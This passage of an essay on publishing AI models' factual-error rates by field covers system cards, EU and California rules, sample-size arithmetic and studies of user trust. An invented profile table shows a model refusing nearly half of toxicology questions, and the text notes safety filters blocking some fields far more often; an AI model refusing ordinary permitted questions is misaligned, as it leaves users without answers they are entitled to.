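Some of this catching up would have happened anyway. A researcher who started in 2023 has no earlier papers, so any output in 2025 counts as growth. Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they compared authors with equal output in the year of the affected paper, but this doesn't fully solve the problem, because those authors can still be at different career stages. More papers also don't necessarily mean more knowledge, especially when editors and readers have to deal with the errors in them. The audit didn't compare native and non-native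 writers of English, so it doesn't measure how much the second group gained.

The reply is a good argument against banning language models, but not against checking references. Authors can keep almost all the help with language and still look up every title they cite. Checking takes a newcomer some time, and more if the databases cover the subject poorly, but a rejected or retracted paper would do them far more harm.

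Authors need to do this even if they never ask a model for references. Springer Nature's head of research integrity told *Nature* that some authors had shown that a translation tool introduced the errors, and that the publisher corrects the paper in such cases. The simplest safeguard for these authors is to compare the reference list before and after using the tool. This needs no database, so it works equally well for papers in journals that databases don't cover.

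## What do developers disclose today, and what do the rules require?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish overall figures for factual errors and capability scores for a few chosen fields, but their reports on GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 don't give error rates by field. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's frontier AI law requires developers to publish these rates.

### Factual errors in system cards

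A system card is the report a developer issues with a new model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model released in June, gives unusually detailed figures on factual errors. Anthropic ran AA-Omniscience without search and counted right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately. The table compares Sonnet 5 with its predecessor and with Claude Mythos 5, a much stronger model. Some figures are calculated from those Anthropic published.

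| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 49% | 46.9% | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 35.0% | 26.5% | 20.9% |
| Abstained | 16% | 26.6% | 5.7% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 50% | 79% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 42% | 36% | 22% |

Sonnet 5 answered slightly fewer questions correctly than Sonnet 4.6, but it also gave fewer wrong answers because it abstained more. Mythos 5 has the highest hallucination rate of the three, but its answers are the most likely to be right. Rankings can therefore look contradictory. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, reports that Claude Fable 5, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, led the AA-Omniscience index in June 2026 but came 15th on the index's measure of avoiding hallucination. A developer could make the same model look excellent or mediocre by publishing only one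 of these figures.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had flagged the second half of Sonnet 5's training run as unhealthy, and it warns that this may have affected the results.

The section on factual errors doesn't split any of these figures by topic, although Anthropic says the test covers 41 topics. If Anthropic used all of the roughly 6,000 questions, it has about 1,000 for each of the six domains, enough to estimate accuracy in law or health to within about 3 percentage points. Each topic would have about 146 questions, enough for an estimate within about 8 points. Lawyers and doctors reading the card see the same overall error rate of 26.5% and can't tell whether the rate for their own work is higher or lower.

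An earlier Anthropic card, published in April 2026 for a preview version of Claude Mythos, came closer to a breakdown by including a separate section on factual errors in several languages. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that card, the test covered 12 languages and drew its questions from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when the test was made. This shows whether a model that learned a fact in one language can use it in another, which matters for regional literatures. The Sonnet 5 card has no such section, but it includes three multilingual capability tests and a general warning that "output quality varies by language".

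OpenAI tests for factual errors very differently. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it collected ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a factual error by an earlier model, and removed identifying details. It then measured how often the new model made any factual error in its response, and how often it repeated the flagged one. According to the card, Astra makes "substantially fewer" errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The rates appear only in a chart. OpenAI warns that they are much higher than in ordinary use, because it chose conversations that were prone to error.

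Real conversations reflect what users ask better than quiz questions do. But if the conversations are chosen from those users flagged, fields where errors are hard to spot will probably be underrepresented, because users can flag only the errors they notice.

The choice can also make the newer model look better by comparison, because a test built from an older model's mistakes makes the older model look worse. The filtering of questions for Humanity's Last Exam had this effect. OpenAI refers only to "prior models", so it is unclear whether the flagged errors include any by GPT-5.6 Sol. If they do, part of Astra's lead comes from how OpenAI selected the conversations.

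OpenAI has kept to this approach. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), both from October, each have only one heading under hallucinations, which covers performance in cases that users flagged.

Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro gave overall scores of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of OpenAI's short factual questions, and 70.5% on FACTS, Google's own factuality tests. Google has released several models since, so the card is weaker evidence of its current practice.

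| Model | Tests of factual errors | Wrong answers and abstentions separated? | Breakdown by field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) | AA-Omniscience | Yes | None |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Conversations that users had flagged | No abstentions in the written results | None described |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | SimpleQA Verified and FACTS | No, one score for each test | None |

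Developers replace their models every few months, so a table like this goes out of date just as quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both appeared in November.

### Capability scores for a few fields

Developers publish results for particular fields, but these measure how well a model performs chosen tasks. The Sonnet 5 card has separate tests for finance, law, healthcare, organic chemistry, structural biology and troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Its capability chapter has no test devoted to history, sociology or ecology.

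OpenAI's choices are similar. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, gives these scores:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| GeneBench Pro (genomics) | 37.1% | 32.3% |
| MedChemBench (medicinal chemistry, internal to OpenAI) | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 60.3% | 59.9% |
| HealthBench Professional (questions from clinicians) | 63.4% | 60.5% |

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a model built for the life sciences, has sections on medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied life sciences. Developers have strong reasons to test these fields first, while no one has a comparable reason to pay for tests of medieval history. Drug companies and hospitals are large potential customers, and biology matters for assessing the risk of weapons.

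These scores can't be used as error rates. A score of 37.1% on genomics tasks doesn't mean that 62.9% of Astra's statements about genomics are false. The health scores illustrate the problem. OpenAI reports four versions of the same test, and Astra scored 95.5 on HealthBench Consensus, 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, 58.3 on the standard version and 36.6 on HealthBench Hard. A reader who saw only one of these scores would form a very different view of the model from a reader who saw another.

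HealthBench graders award points for meeting criteria in a rubric, so longer answers have more chances to score. OpenAI therefore adjusts the totals for length. On HealthBench Professional, it deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score fell from 68.2 to 64.7. The adjustment is sensible, but it makes the score even less like a count of mistakes.

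A model's listed score for a field may include answers from another model. OpenAI's launch page gives Claude Fable 5.1 58.1% on HealthBench Professional, but a footnote says that Claude Opus 5 answered the questions Fable 5.1 refused. Since safety filters block questions in some fields far more often than in others, an error profile would need to count refusals separately from abstentions and name any substitute model.

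### What a relative claim leaves out

Developers often announce progress as a percentage reduction in errors. VentureBeat's *GPT-5.3 Instant cuts hallucinations by 26.8%* reports OpenAI's claim of up to 26.8% fewer hallucinations than the previous model, based on two internal tests, one of which covered high-stakes fields such as medicine, finance and law. OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts. *OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports a third such claim, made in August 2026, of about 68% fewer responses with a factual error than GPT-5.5 Instant.

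A relative figure omits the starting rate. A 52.5% reduction could mean that the share of false claims fell from 20% to 9.5%, or from 2% to 0.95%. A doctor would still have to check every answer in the first case, and might reasonably check only the important ones in the second.

It also pools the fields. In this invented example, each model makes the same number of claims in each field:

| | False claims, older model | False claims, newer model | Change |
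|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 120 | 30 | −75% |
| Finance | 50 | 25 | −50% |
| Law | 30 | 40 | +33% |
| All three | 200 | 95 | −52.5% |

The developer could truthfully announce 52.5% fewer false claims on medical, financial and legal prompts even if the newer model were worse at law. There is no evidence that GPT-5.5 Instant is worse at law, but the headline figure would be the same if it were, so a lawyer can't rely on it.

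Answer length also affects the share of responses that contain an error. Van Weelie reports that OpenAI tuned the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol to give shorter, more direct answers. If 2% of a model's claims are false, independently of one another, an answer with 20 claims has a 33% chance of containing at least one error, and an answer with eight claims has a 15% chance. Shortening the answers would reduce the share of responses with an error by 55%, even though each claim is just as likely to be false. Users may well prefer the shorter answers, but they would be wrong to trust individual claims more. OpenAI already adjusts its health scores for length, and a comparison of error rates needs a similar adjustment or a count of errors per claim.

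More abstentions can have the same effect, as Sonnet 5's results show. It gave 24% fewer wrong answers than Sonnet 4.6, but also about 4% fewer correct ones. Readers need the full set of figures to see both changes.

The three OpenAI claims also can't be multiplied to work out total progress, because one counts false claims, another counts responses with at least one error, and OpenAI may have used different prompts for each.

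### Figures that change after publication

A published error rate is useful only if readers know what it measures and how precisely. The launch page for GPT-6 Astra lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.2%. The benchmark appears to test how often a model makes misleading claims about its own abilities, such as saying it can use a tool that it doesn't have. A low score would be reassuring about that behaviour but would not be evidence about the model's reliability in chemistry or law. Yet readers would naturally take the 4.2% to be the share of Astra's factual statements that are false.

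The published figure also changed temporarily. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the page from 3 September. Astra's rate was 4.2% at first, 2% by early evening and 4.2% again by the next day. GPT-5.6 Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the particular run. That variation is minor for a score of 60%, but it is about as large as a rate of 4.2%.

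Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives "barely any details about the evaluation" and omits even the number of test items. Without that number, nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the sampling error. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points with 500 items and about 0.6 points with 5,000.

The card itself documents corrections better. Its dated change log records that OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench scores on 22 September because of a misconfigured test, which is why the card now gives 64.7 for HealthBench Professional and the launch page gives 63.4%. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that shifting scores are normal before a launch and that companies should report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a figure.

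Even a stable, well-documented figure may describe a slightly different product from the one people use. OpenAI's launch scores are the highest the model achieved at any level of reasoning effort, and the company notes that ChatGPT may give somewhat different output. A model's name can also cover more than one version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) says that ChatGPT used a new GPT-5.6 Sol from 6 August, while the company's coding and work tools kept the July version. An error profile for "GPT-5.6 Sol" would need to specify which version it covers.

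### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act sets separate duties for general-purpose models, such as GPT-6 Astra, and high-risk systems, which are products used for sensitive purposes such as hiring. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began.

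Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, including the results of its evaluations, and to give it to regulators on request. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The developer doesn't have to publish the documentation or this information. The main thing it must publish about the model under the Act is a summary of the training content.

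For the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk, an annex requires the documentation to cover evaluation results, criteria and metrics, along with the method for identifying limitations. A regulator could argue that poor accuracy in toxicology is a limitation it should include. But the annex doesn't mention scientific fields, and researchers who use the model would have no right to see the documentation.

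Developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The standard form in its transparency chapter covers matters such as the model's size, licence, training data and energy use, but has no entry for error rates. The safety chapter concentrates on four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Frequent errors about a subject such as Indonesian fisheries do not fall under any of these.

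The duties for high-risk systems come closer to requiring a breakdown by subject. Article 15 requires the instructions for such a system to state its level of accuracy and the metrics used. The technical documentation must also give its accuracy for the specific groups of people it will be used on, but not for each subject. A company selling software that marks exams might have to report accuracy for different groups of students, but could still give one overall figure for history and chemistry.

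Most research use falls outside the Act's high-risk list. The list does include tools that help judges research the law, and the makers of those tools would have to state how accurate they are for that purpose, in effect giving an accuracy figure for one field. A general chatbot that a historian uses to find sources wouldn't need such a figure. The Act also entirely exempts systems built solely for scientific research.

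Under the Act as passed, most of the high-risk duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and education, so the date is worth checking in the current version of the law. A delay would change when companies have to state accuracy, but it wouldn't require them to state it by field.

### California's frontier AI law

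California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. Any developer that releases a covered model must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses, the languages it supports and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines in terms of events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

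This law doesn't require developers to measure factual accuracy, overall or by field. A developer must list the languages a model supports but doesn't have to state how well it works in each. The law also prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Ordinary rules on deceptive advertising still apply to claims about hallucinations, but only if a company chooses to make them.

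Anthropic's practice reflects this division. The Sonnet 5 card refers readers to a separate compliance framework for California's law and the EU code, and describes that framework as covering systemic risk. The card's figures on factual errors therefore appear to be voluntary under both the law and the code.

### Model cards and the transparency index

The idea of breaking down results predates today's system cards. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers issue a one- to two-page document with each machine-learning model. The developer would state the model's purpose, choose the factors likely to affect its performance, such as the age of the people in a photograph or the type of camera, and report results separately for each. One example, for a program that detects smiles, gave error rates for older and younger men and women, with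 margins of error.

The proposal adapts easily to language models. A developer would produce an error profile by choosing academic field and language as factors, then reporting wrong answers and abstentions for each. But Mitchell and colleagues left the choice of factors to the developer, so a company can issue a model card that omits the factor most important to a given user.

System cards are now far longer than originally proposed, but they don't apply this part of the proposal to factual errors. Claude Sonnet 5's card runs to about 145 pages. Much of it covers dangerous capabilities, misuse and the model's own conduct, which were outside the scope of the 2019 proposal, a paper about classifiers. About two pages cover factual recall on AA-Omniscience.

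Outside pressure has had mixed results. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 indicators of disclosure about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The researchers changed both the indicators and the set of companies between editions, so the fall doesn't prove that any one company became more secretive. IBM's score shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers and still sell its models. But the indicators cover everything from training data to a model's effects on society, so a high score doesn't guarantee that researchers can find out how often a model is wrong in their own field.

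## Should developers publish error rates for each field?

Developers should probably publish error rates for broad fields, because they are well placed to measure these rates and users often can't see the errors. The case is weaker for narrow subfields, where a precise figure would need far larger tests than developers now use. It is also uncertain how many users would change their behaviour.

### The case for disclosure

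People can learn from experience how far to trust a model only in fields where they can recognise its errors. A chemist will notice a false claim about a reaction but may accept one about contract law. People therefore most need published error rates for the fields they know least about.

An overall average is a poor substitute for error rates by field, and it misleads users most in the fields where the model is weakest. Suppose a model is tested on the same number of questions in each of ten fields, and answers 85% correctly in nine of them and 40% in the tenth. Its average is 80.5%. Users in the nine strong fields who rely on that average will be slightly too cautious, but users in the tenth will expect about twice as many correct answers as they get.

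*Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example, from outside language models, of how an overall accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups. A program that classified faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin.

Developers can also estimate the mix of questions that different users ask from their records of conversations, while outside testers mostly have to guess. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) argues that reliability depends on a user's mix of tasks as well as on the model. If a model gets 2% of common questions in a field wrong and 30% of rare ones, a student who asks 90% common questions will see an error rate of 4.8%, while a specialist who asks equal numbers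 of each will see 16%.

Several researchers have argued for more detailed reporting. Burnell and colleagues want scores broken down by any feature likely to affect performance, along with the result for every test question. Jackson and colleagues call domain-specific evaluation essential for work that needs specialised knowledge. *Epistemic Alignment* (2025) argues that developers could judge whether a language model is the right tool for a question, instead of leaving that to users. A table of error rates by academic field would be one way to carry out these general proposals.

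### Objections and replies

A profile describes one version of a model, and developers replace their models every few months. Old figures can overstate or understate a new model's reliability. In Naser's audit, the share of untraceable references rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between two generations of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have missed the increase because it didn't test references, and a regular profile that covered them would have revealed it. Most of the work in producing a profile is writing and checking the questions, which a developer can reuse for each new model. The risk of outdated figures therefore doesn't justify withholding profiles, but each one should carry a version and date.

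Published questions can also leak into training text, which lets a model score well by remembering the answers. Zahra and colleagues quote a 2026 Anthropic system card which reports that most of the question-and-answer pairs from one test, CharXiv Reasoning, appeared in the training data. Developers can avoid this by publishing the results and keeping most of the questions secret. Jackson and colleagues release only a tenth of their questions. The AAIMES Network, a group of government AI institutes, gives similar advice in *What information should AI evaluators share?* and also suggests comparing scores on secret and published questions to detect leaks. But secrecy prevents outside specialists from checking the answer keys for errors, so an independent body may need to hold the questions and arrange confidential checks.

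A figure for chemistry can hide a gap between organic and inorganic chemistry, just as an overall average hides gaps between disciplines. This is a reason to publish more detail. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, link every score to a test, a subcategory such as algebra, and a scoring rule, so that readers can see exactly what an average includes. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, warn that some design choices change the results of a breakdown. A developer could exploit this by reporting either "chemistry" or "organic chemistry", depending on which looks better. Fixing the list of fields before testing would prevent this.

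Fear of liability may discourage developers from publishing error rates. If a developer published an error rate of 40% in toxicology, a lawyer could cite it after someone relied on a wrong answer. Burnell and colleagues describe a similar fear among researchers, that sharing detailed results would let others find flaws in their systems. But withholding the rates has legal risks too, since a court may order a company to hand over its internal tests, and a clear warning may help the company's defence. Developers already publish some unflattering figures, such as Claude Sonnet 5's error rate of 26.5% on one set of questions.

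A more serious danger is that a developer will avoid testing its model in fields where it performs poorly, so that it has nothing to disclose. Only a duty to report on a fixed list of fields would reliably prevent this, and current law doesn't impose one. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Study rethinking how we report AI research*, Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the article with Burnell, acknowledges that new publishing habits won't be enough because companies develop so much of AI, and raises the possibility of regulatory approval like that for medical products.

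Developers would also be testing their own models. Reuel and colleagues collected about 100,000 published results and found that only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of model-test pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences have innocent explanations, because the comparison ignores sampling error and the organisations may have used different settings. But developers rarely published their settings. For 180 pairs that both developers and outsiders had tested, developers gave none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and outsiders gave 16.6% of them. A profile will be much more credible if an outsider can repeat at least part of it.

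### Do people act on accuracy figures?

Publishing low scores could drive people away from language models in neglected fields, where they may have few other sources of help. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) provides some evidence against this. In the study, 225 paid online workers classified hotel reviews, satellite images or birds. One group had no help, and a second saw suggestions from a simulated AI system described as 90% accurate. A third also saw warnings on the kinds of item where the system was right only 20% or 40% of the time.

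The warnings had no significant effect on how much people trusted the system, how helpful they found it or how willing they were to use it again. This is only weak reassurance, because each group had about 25 people, too few to rule out a moderate effect, and because a historian can more easily give up on a tool than a worker paid to complete a task.

The warnings seem to have helped people make better decisions in some tasks. In two of the three, people who saw warnings were significantly more accurate than people working without AI, while people who saw only the suggestions were not. But the difference between the two groups with AI wasn't significant in any task overall. The clearest benefit came with two similar woodpeckers. People could often tell them apart unaided, but without a warning they followed the system's wrong suggestions.

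Knowing that a system is weak doesn't always help people correct its errors. Each hotel review was either genuine or fake, so where the system was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. The warnings still made no significant difference on those reviews. A researcher who knows that a model is weak on Indonesian fisheries has a harder task, because rejecting one of many possible answers doesn't reveal the right one. But the researcher can look the answer up elsewhere, which the workers couldn't easily do.

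Publishing error rates probably matters most when a model is worse than people expect. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024) asked people to read transcripts of an old American game show and guess which of three contestants was telling the truth. They then saw an AI system's guesses, which were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and could switch to them. With the 20% system, people who didn't know its accuracy did worse than they had on their own, while people who knew avoided this loss. With the 60% system, people improved by a similar amount whether or not they knew its accuracy. The study found that people relied on the weaker systems because they expected them to be better than they were. Someone who has seen a model write excellent code may similarly expect too much of it in medieval history.

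A general accuracy figure can raise trust in a system even when the figure is poor. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that people put more trust in a program that detected fake reviews when they were told its accuracy, even if the figure was 50%, no better than a coin toss. Trust fell only slightly as the stated accuracy dropped from 87% to 50%. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) tested 175 adults and found that four different kinds of information about a system all raised trust in it. People also followed wrong advice when they knew that the system wasn't confident. However, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020) found that an accuracy statement did not significantly increase trust.

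How much people rely on an answer also depends on its subject. *Rel-A.I* (2024) tested how people respond to different levels of expressed confidence, and found that they relied more on answers in mathematics than in law, philosophy or religion. The same warning might therefore make people more cautious about legal answers than mathematical ones.

People may find evidence more useful than an error rate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which 208 online workers checking facts overwhelmingly rated the underlying evidence as the most useful information, whether the AI system was right or wrong. But people may not check the evidence they say they value. *Epistemic Alignment* cites a finding by Ding and colleagues that citations raised users' trust even when the citations were randomly generated.

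None of these experiments gave researchers a table of error rates for their own field and others. Most used simple tasks, and several used simulated or now outdated systems. Still, the results suggest that a short warning beside an answer in a field where the model is less reliable would help more than a general accuracy figure or a table deep in a 145-page system card.

### How many questions a profile needs

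AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, or about 143 per topic. Suppose a model scores 60% on one topic and 50% on another. The 95% margin of error on the difference is:

- 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 143 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 143) = 0.115, or 11.5 points

The gap of 10 points is smaller than the margin, so the test can't show which topic the model knows better. A larger test could. The number of questions per field needed to detect a difference d between two scores near 50% is roughly:

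- n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / d²

The 1.96 sets the usual 95% confidence level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, so it would detect a real difference of that size four times out of five.

| Difference to detect | Questions per field | Questions for 42 fields |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | about 100 | about 4,100 |
| 10 points | about 390 | about 16,500 |
| 5 points | about 1,570 | about 65,900 |

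Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many questions. With 143 questions per topic, AA-Omniscience can reliably detect only differences of at least about 17 points between topics. If its six domains have about 1,000 questions each, it can detect differences of about 6 points between them. Jackson and colleagues consider the released tenth of the questions too small a set for scores by domain. On that set, a score near 50% on one topic would be uncertain by 26 points either way.

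Comparing two models on one topic takes fewer questions if both answer the same ones, because only the questions on which they differ affect the comparison. Suppose one model scores 60% and the other 50% on the same 143 questions, and on a fifth of them one model is right and the other wrong. The margin of error on the difference is then about 7 points, instead of the 11.5 it would be if each model had answered a separate set of 143 questions, so the 10-point gap is statistically significant.

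A profile is also less certain than these figures suggest if many of its questions are similar, because similar questions provide less information than varied ones. SimpleQA has 117 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, but a few would measure a model's knowledge of Colombia almost as well. If a topic's 143 questions came in groups of five on the same narrow subject, with a correlation of 0.3 between results within a group, they would provide only as much information as about 65 independent questions.

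A large table also produces false differences by chance. Forty-two topics form 861 pairs. Even if a model knew every topic equally well, about 43 of those pairs would appear to differ at the 95% level.

Profiling 42 fields precisely enough to detect 5-point differences is expensive but feasible. A program can write the questions, as in AA-Omniscience, but specialists should check the answers. At ten minutes each, checking 65,900 questions would take about 11,000 hours, or roughly six people working for a year. That is a small cost for a large developer, especially if it can reuse the questions. The same precision for 1,000 subfields would take nearly 1.6 million questions, so estimates for narrow subfields will probably have wider margins of error.

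### What a usable profile would contain

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers on how developers report test results and proposes a short standard summary. The summary lists the languages tested, the score on each test and how the tester worded the prompts. The paper's example for the open model OLMo 2 gives nine capability scores but doesn't break any of them down by subject.

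An error profile could fill this gap. The example below describes version 3.1 of an imaginary model, released on 2 November 2026 and tested on 20 November. The margin applies to the share of right answers. The specialists had the same access to search as the model.

| Field | Search | Questions | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Refused | Margin (points) | Specialists right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
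| Organic chemistry | No | 1,600 | 64% | 22% | 14% | 0% | ±2.4 | 71% |
| Organic chemistry | Yes | 1,600 | 81% | 13% | 6% | 0% | ±1.9 | 84% |
| Toxicology | No | 400 | 38% | 9% | 8% | 45% | ±4.8 | 66% |
| Toxicology | Yes | 400 | 41% | 7% | 6% | 46% | ±4.8 | 85% |
| Indonesian fisheries | No | 150 | 31% | 52% | 17% | 0% | ±7.4 | 58% |
| Indonesian fisheries | Yes | 150 | 44% | 41% | 15% | 0% | ±7.9 | 83% |

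With search, the model answers a similar share of questions correctly in toxicology and Indonesian fisheries, but it fails differently in each. In toxicology it refuses nearly half the questions, and only about 15% of the answers it gives are wrong, close to the 14% in organic chemistry. In Indonesian fisheries, 48% of its answers are wrong. A toxicologist therefore needs another tool for the refused questions, while a fisheries researcher needs to check every answer.

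The specialists' scores help show whether a low score comes from a weak model or from hard questions. With search, the model is 3 points behind the specialists in organic chemistry and 39 points behind in fisheries, so hard questions can't explain most of the fisheries result. Specialists needn't answer every question, because a random sample of 200 questions would give their score to within about 7 points.

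The profile's questions test recall, so it would need separate tables for references and data analysis. If the questions are harder than those people usually ask, the profile will also overstate the error rate in ordinary use. A developer could correct for this by weighting the results to match the questions in its conversation records, and should then publish both the weighted and unweighted results. Dhar and colleagues also recommend giving readers a clear way to challenge a figure, which would let specialists report errors in the answer keys.

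### Alternatives to disclosure by developers

Independent testers can compare rival developers' models on the same questions without a stake in the result. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) shows that they can also break down results by discipline. For OpenAI's o4-mini, a checking model judged that 39.6% of answers in computer science, 38.9% in chemistry, 33.4% in biology and 32.1% in physics contained hallucinations. But Claude Sonnet 3.7 did better than Llama 4 Scout under one scoring method and worse under another. Independent testers also lack the developers' records of what people ask.

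Confidence stated with each answer, unlike a profile, can separate good answers from bad ones within a field. From a profile, the fisheries researcher can learn that about half the answers are wrong, but not which half. Users seem to want this information. In *From keywords to semantics* (2025), people interviewed about searching for data sets thought a system should state when it was uncertain.

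But calibration can vary between fields. *LADDER* (2026) compared 18 models' estimates of their own accuracy in different domains with their actual accuracy. The estimates were better than a constant guess for 14 of the models, but some were wrong about overall accuracy and some about which domains were weaker. Developers can correct confidence scores topic by topic, but *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that this requires test data representative of each domain. Reliable confidence scores therefore require much the same data as an error profile, so a developer that collects the data could offer both.

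Automatic checks at journals can stop an error even when the author has ignored every warning, and they work whichever model the author used. But they cover only references, and they miss some fabricated ones. In İlter's corrected audit of survey papers, the first automatic pass marked 49 references as possible fabrications. Only five were, and the pass missed eight other fabricated references whose titles resembled those of real papers. Topaz and colleagues also point out that an audit of published papers can't show which model invented a reference or how often that model invents them.

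A researcher's own test is the only one of these methods that measures the questions that researcher actually asks, with the same wording and search tools. It could take an afternoon:

1. Choose about 50 questions at random from past work, including some routine ones.
2. Write down the correct answers before asking the model.
3. Save each reply exactly as the model gave it, before any other program or person changes it. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) stresses this step, because later corrections hide the model's own errors.
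4. Count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

The random choice matters because a collection of memorable failures doesn't give an error rate. Zhao illustrates this with a classic study of IBM software, in which about a third of the known faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. A hundred such faults together cause one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many failures as a single fault that causes one every five years.

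With 50 questions, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way. Even if the model gets all 50 right, its true error rate could be as high as 6%. A test of this size can identify a field where the model is very weak, but it is too small to choose between two good models. For references, asking the same question again is an easy extra check. In Naser's audit, 88.9% of the references that a model repeated were real, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once.

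A researcher's own test of a model is least practical in an unfamiliar field, because a specialist has to supply the right answers.
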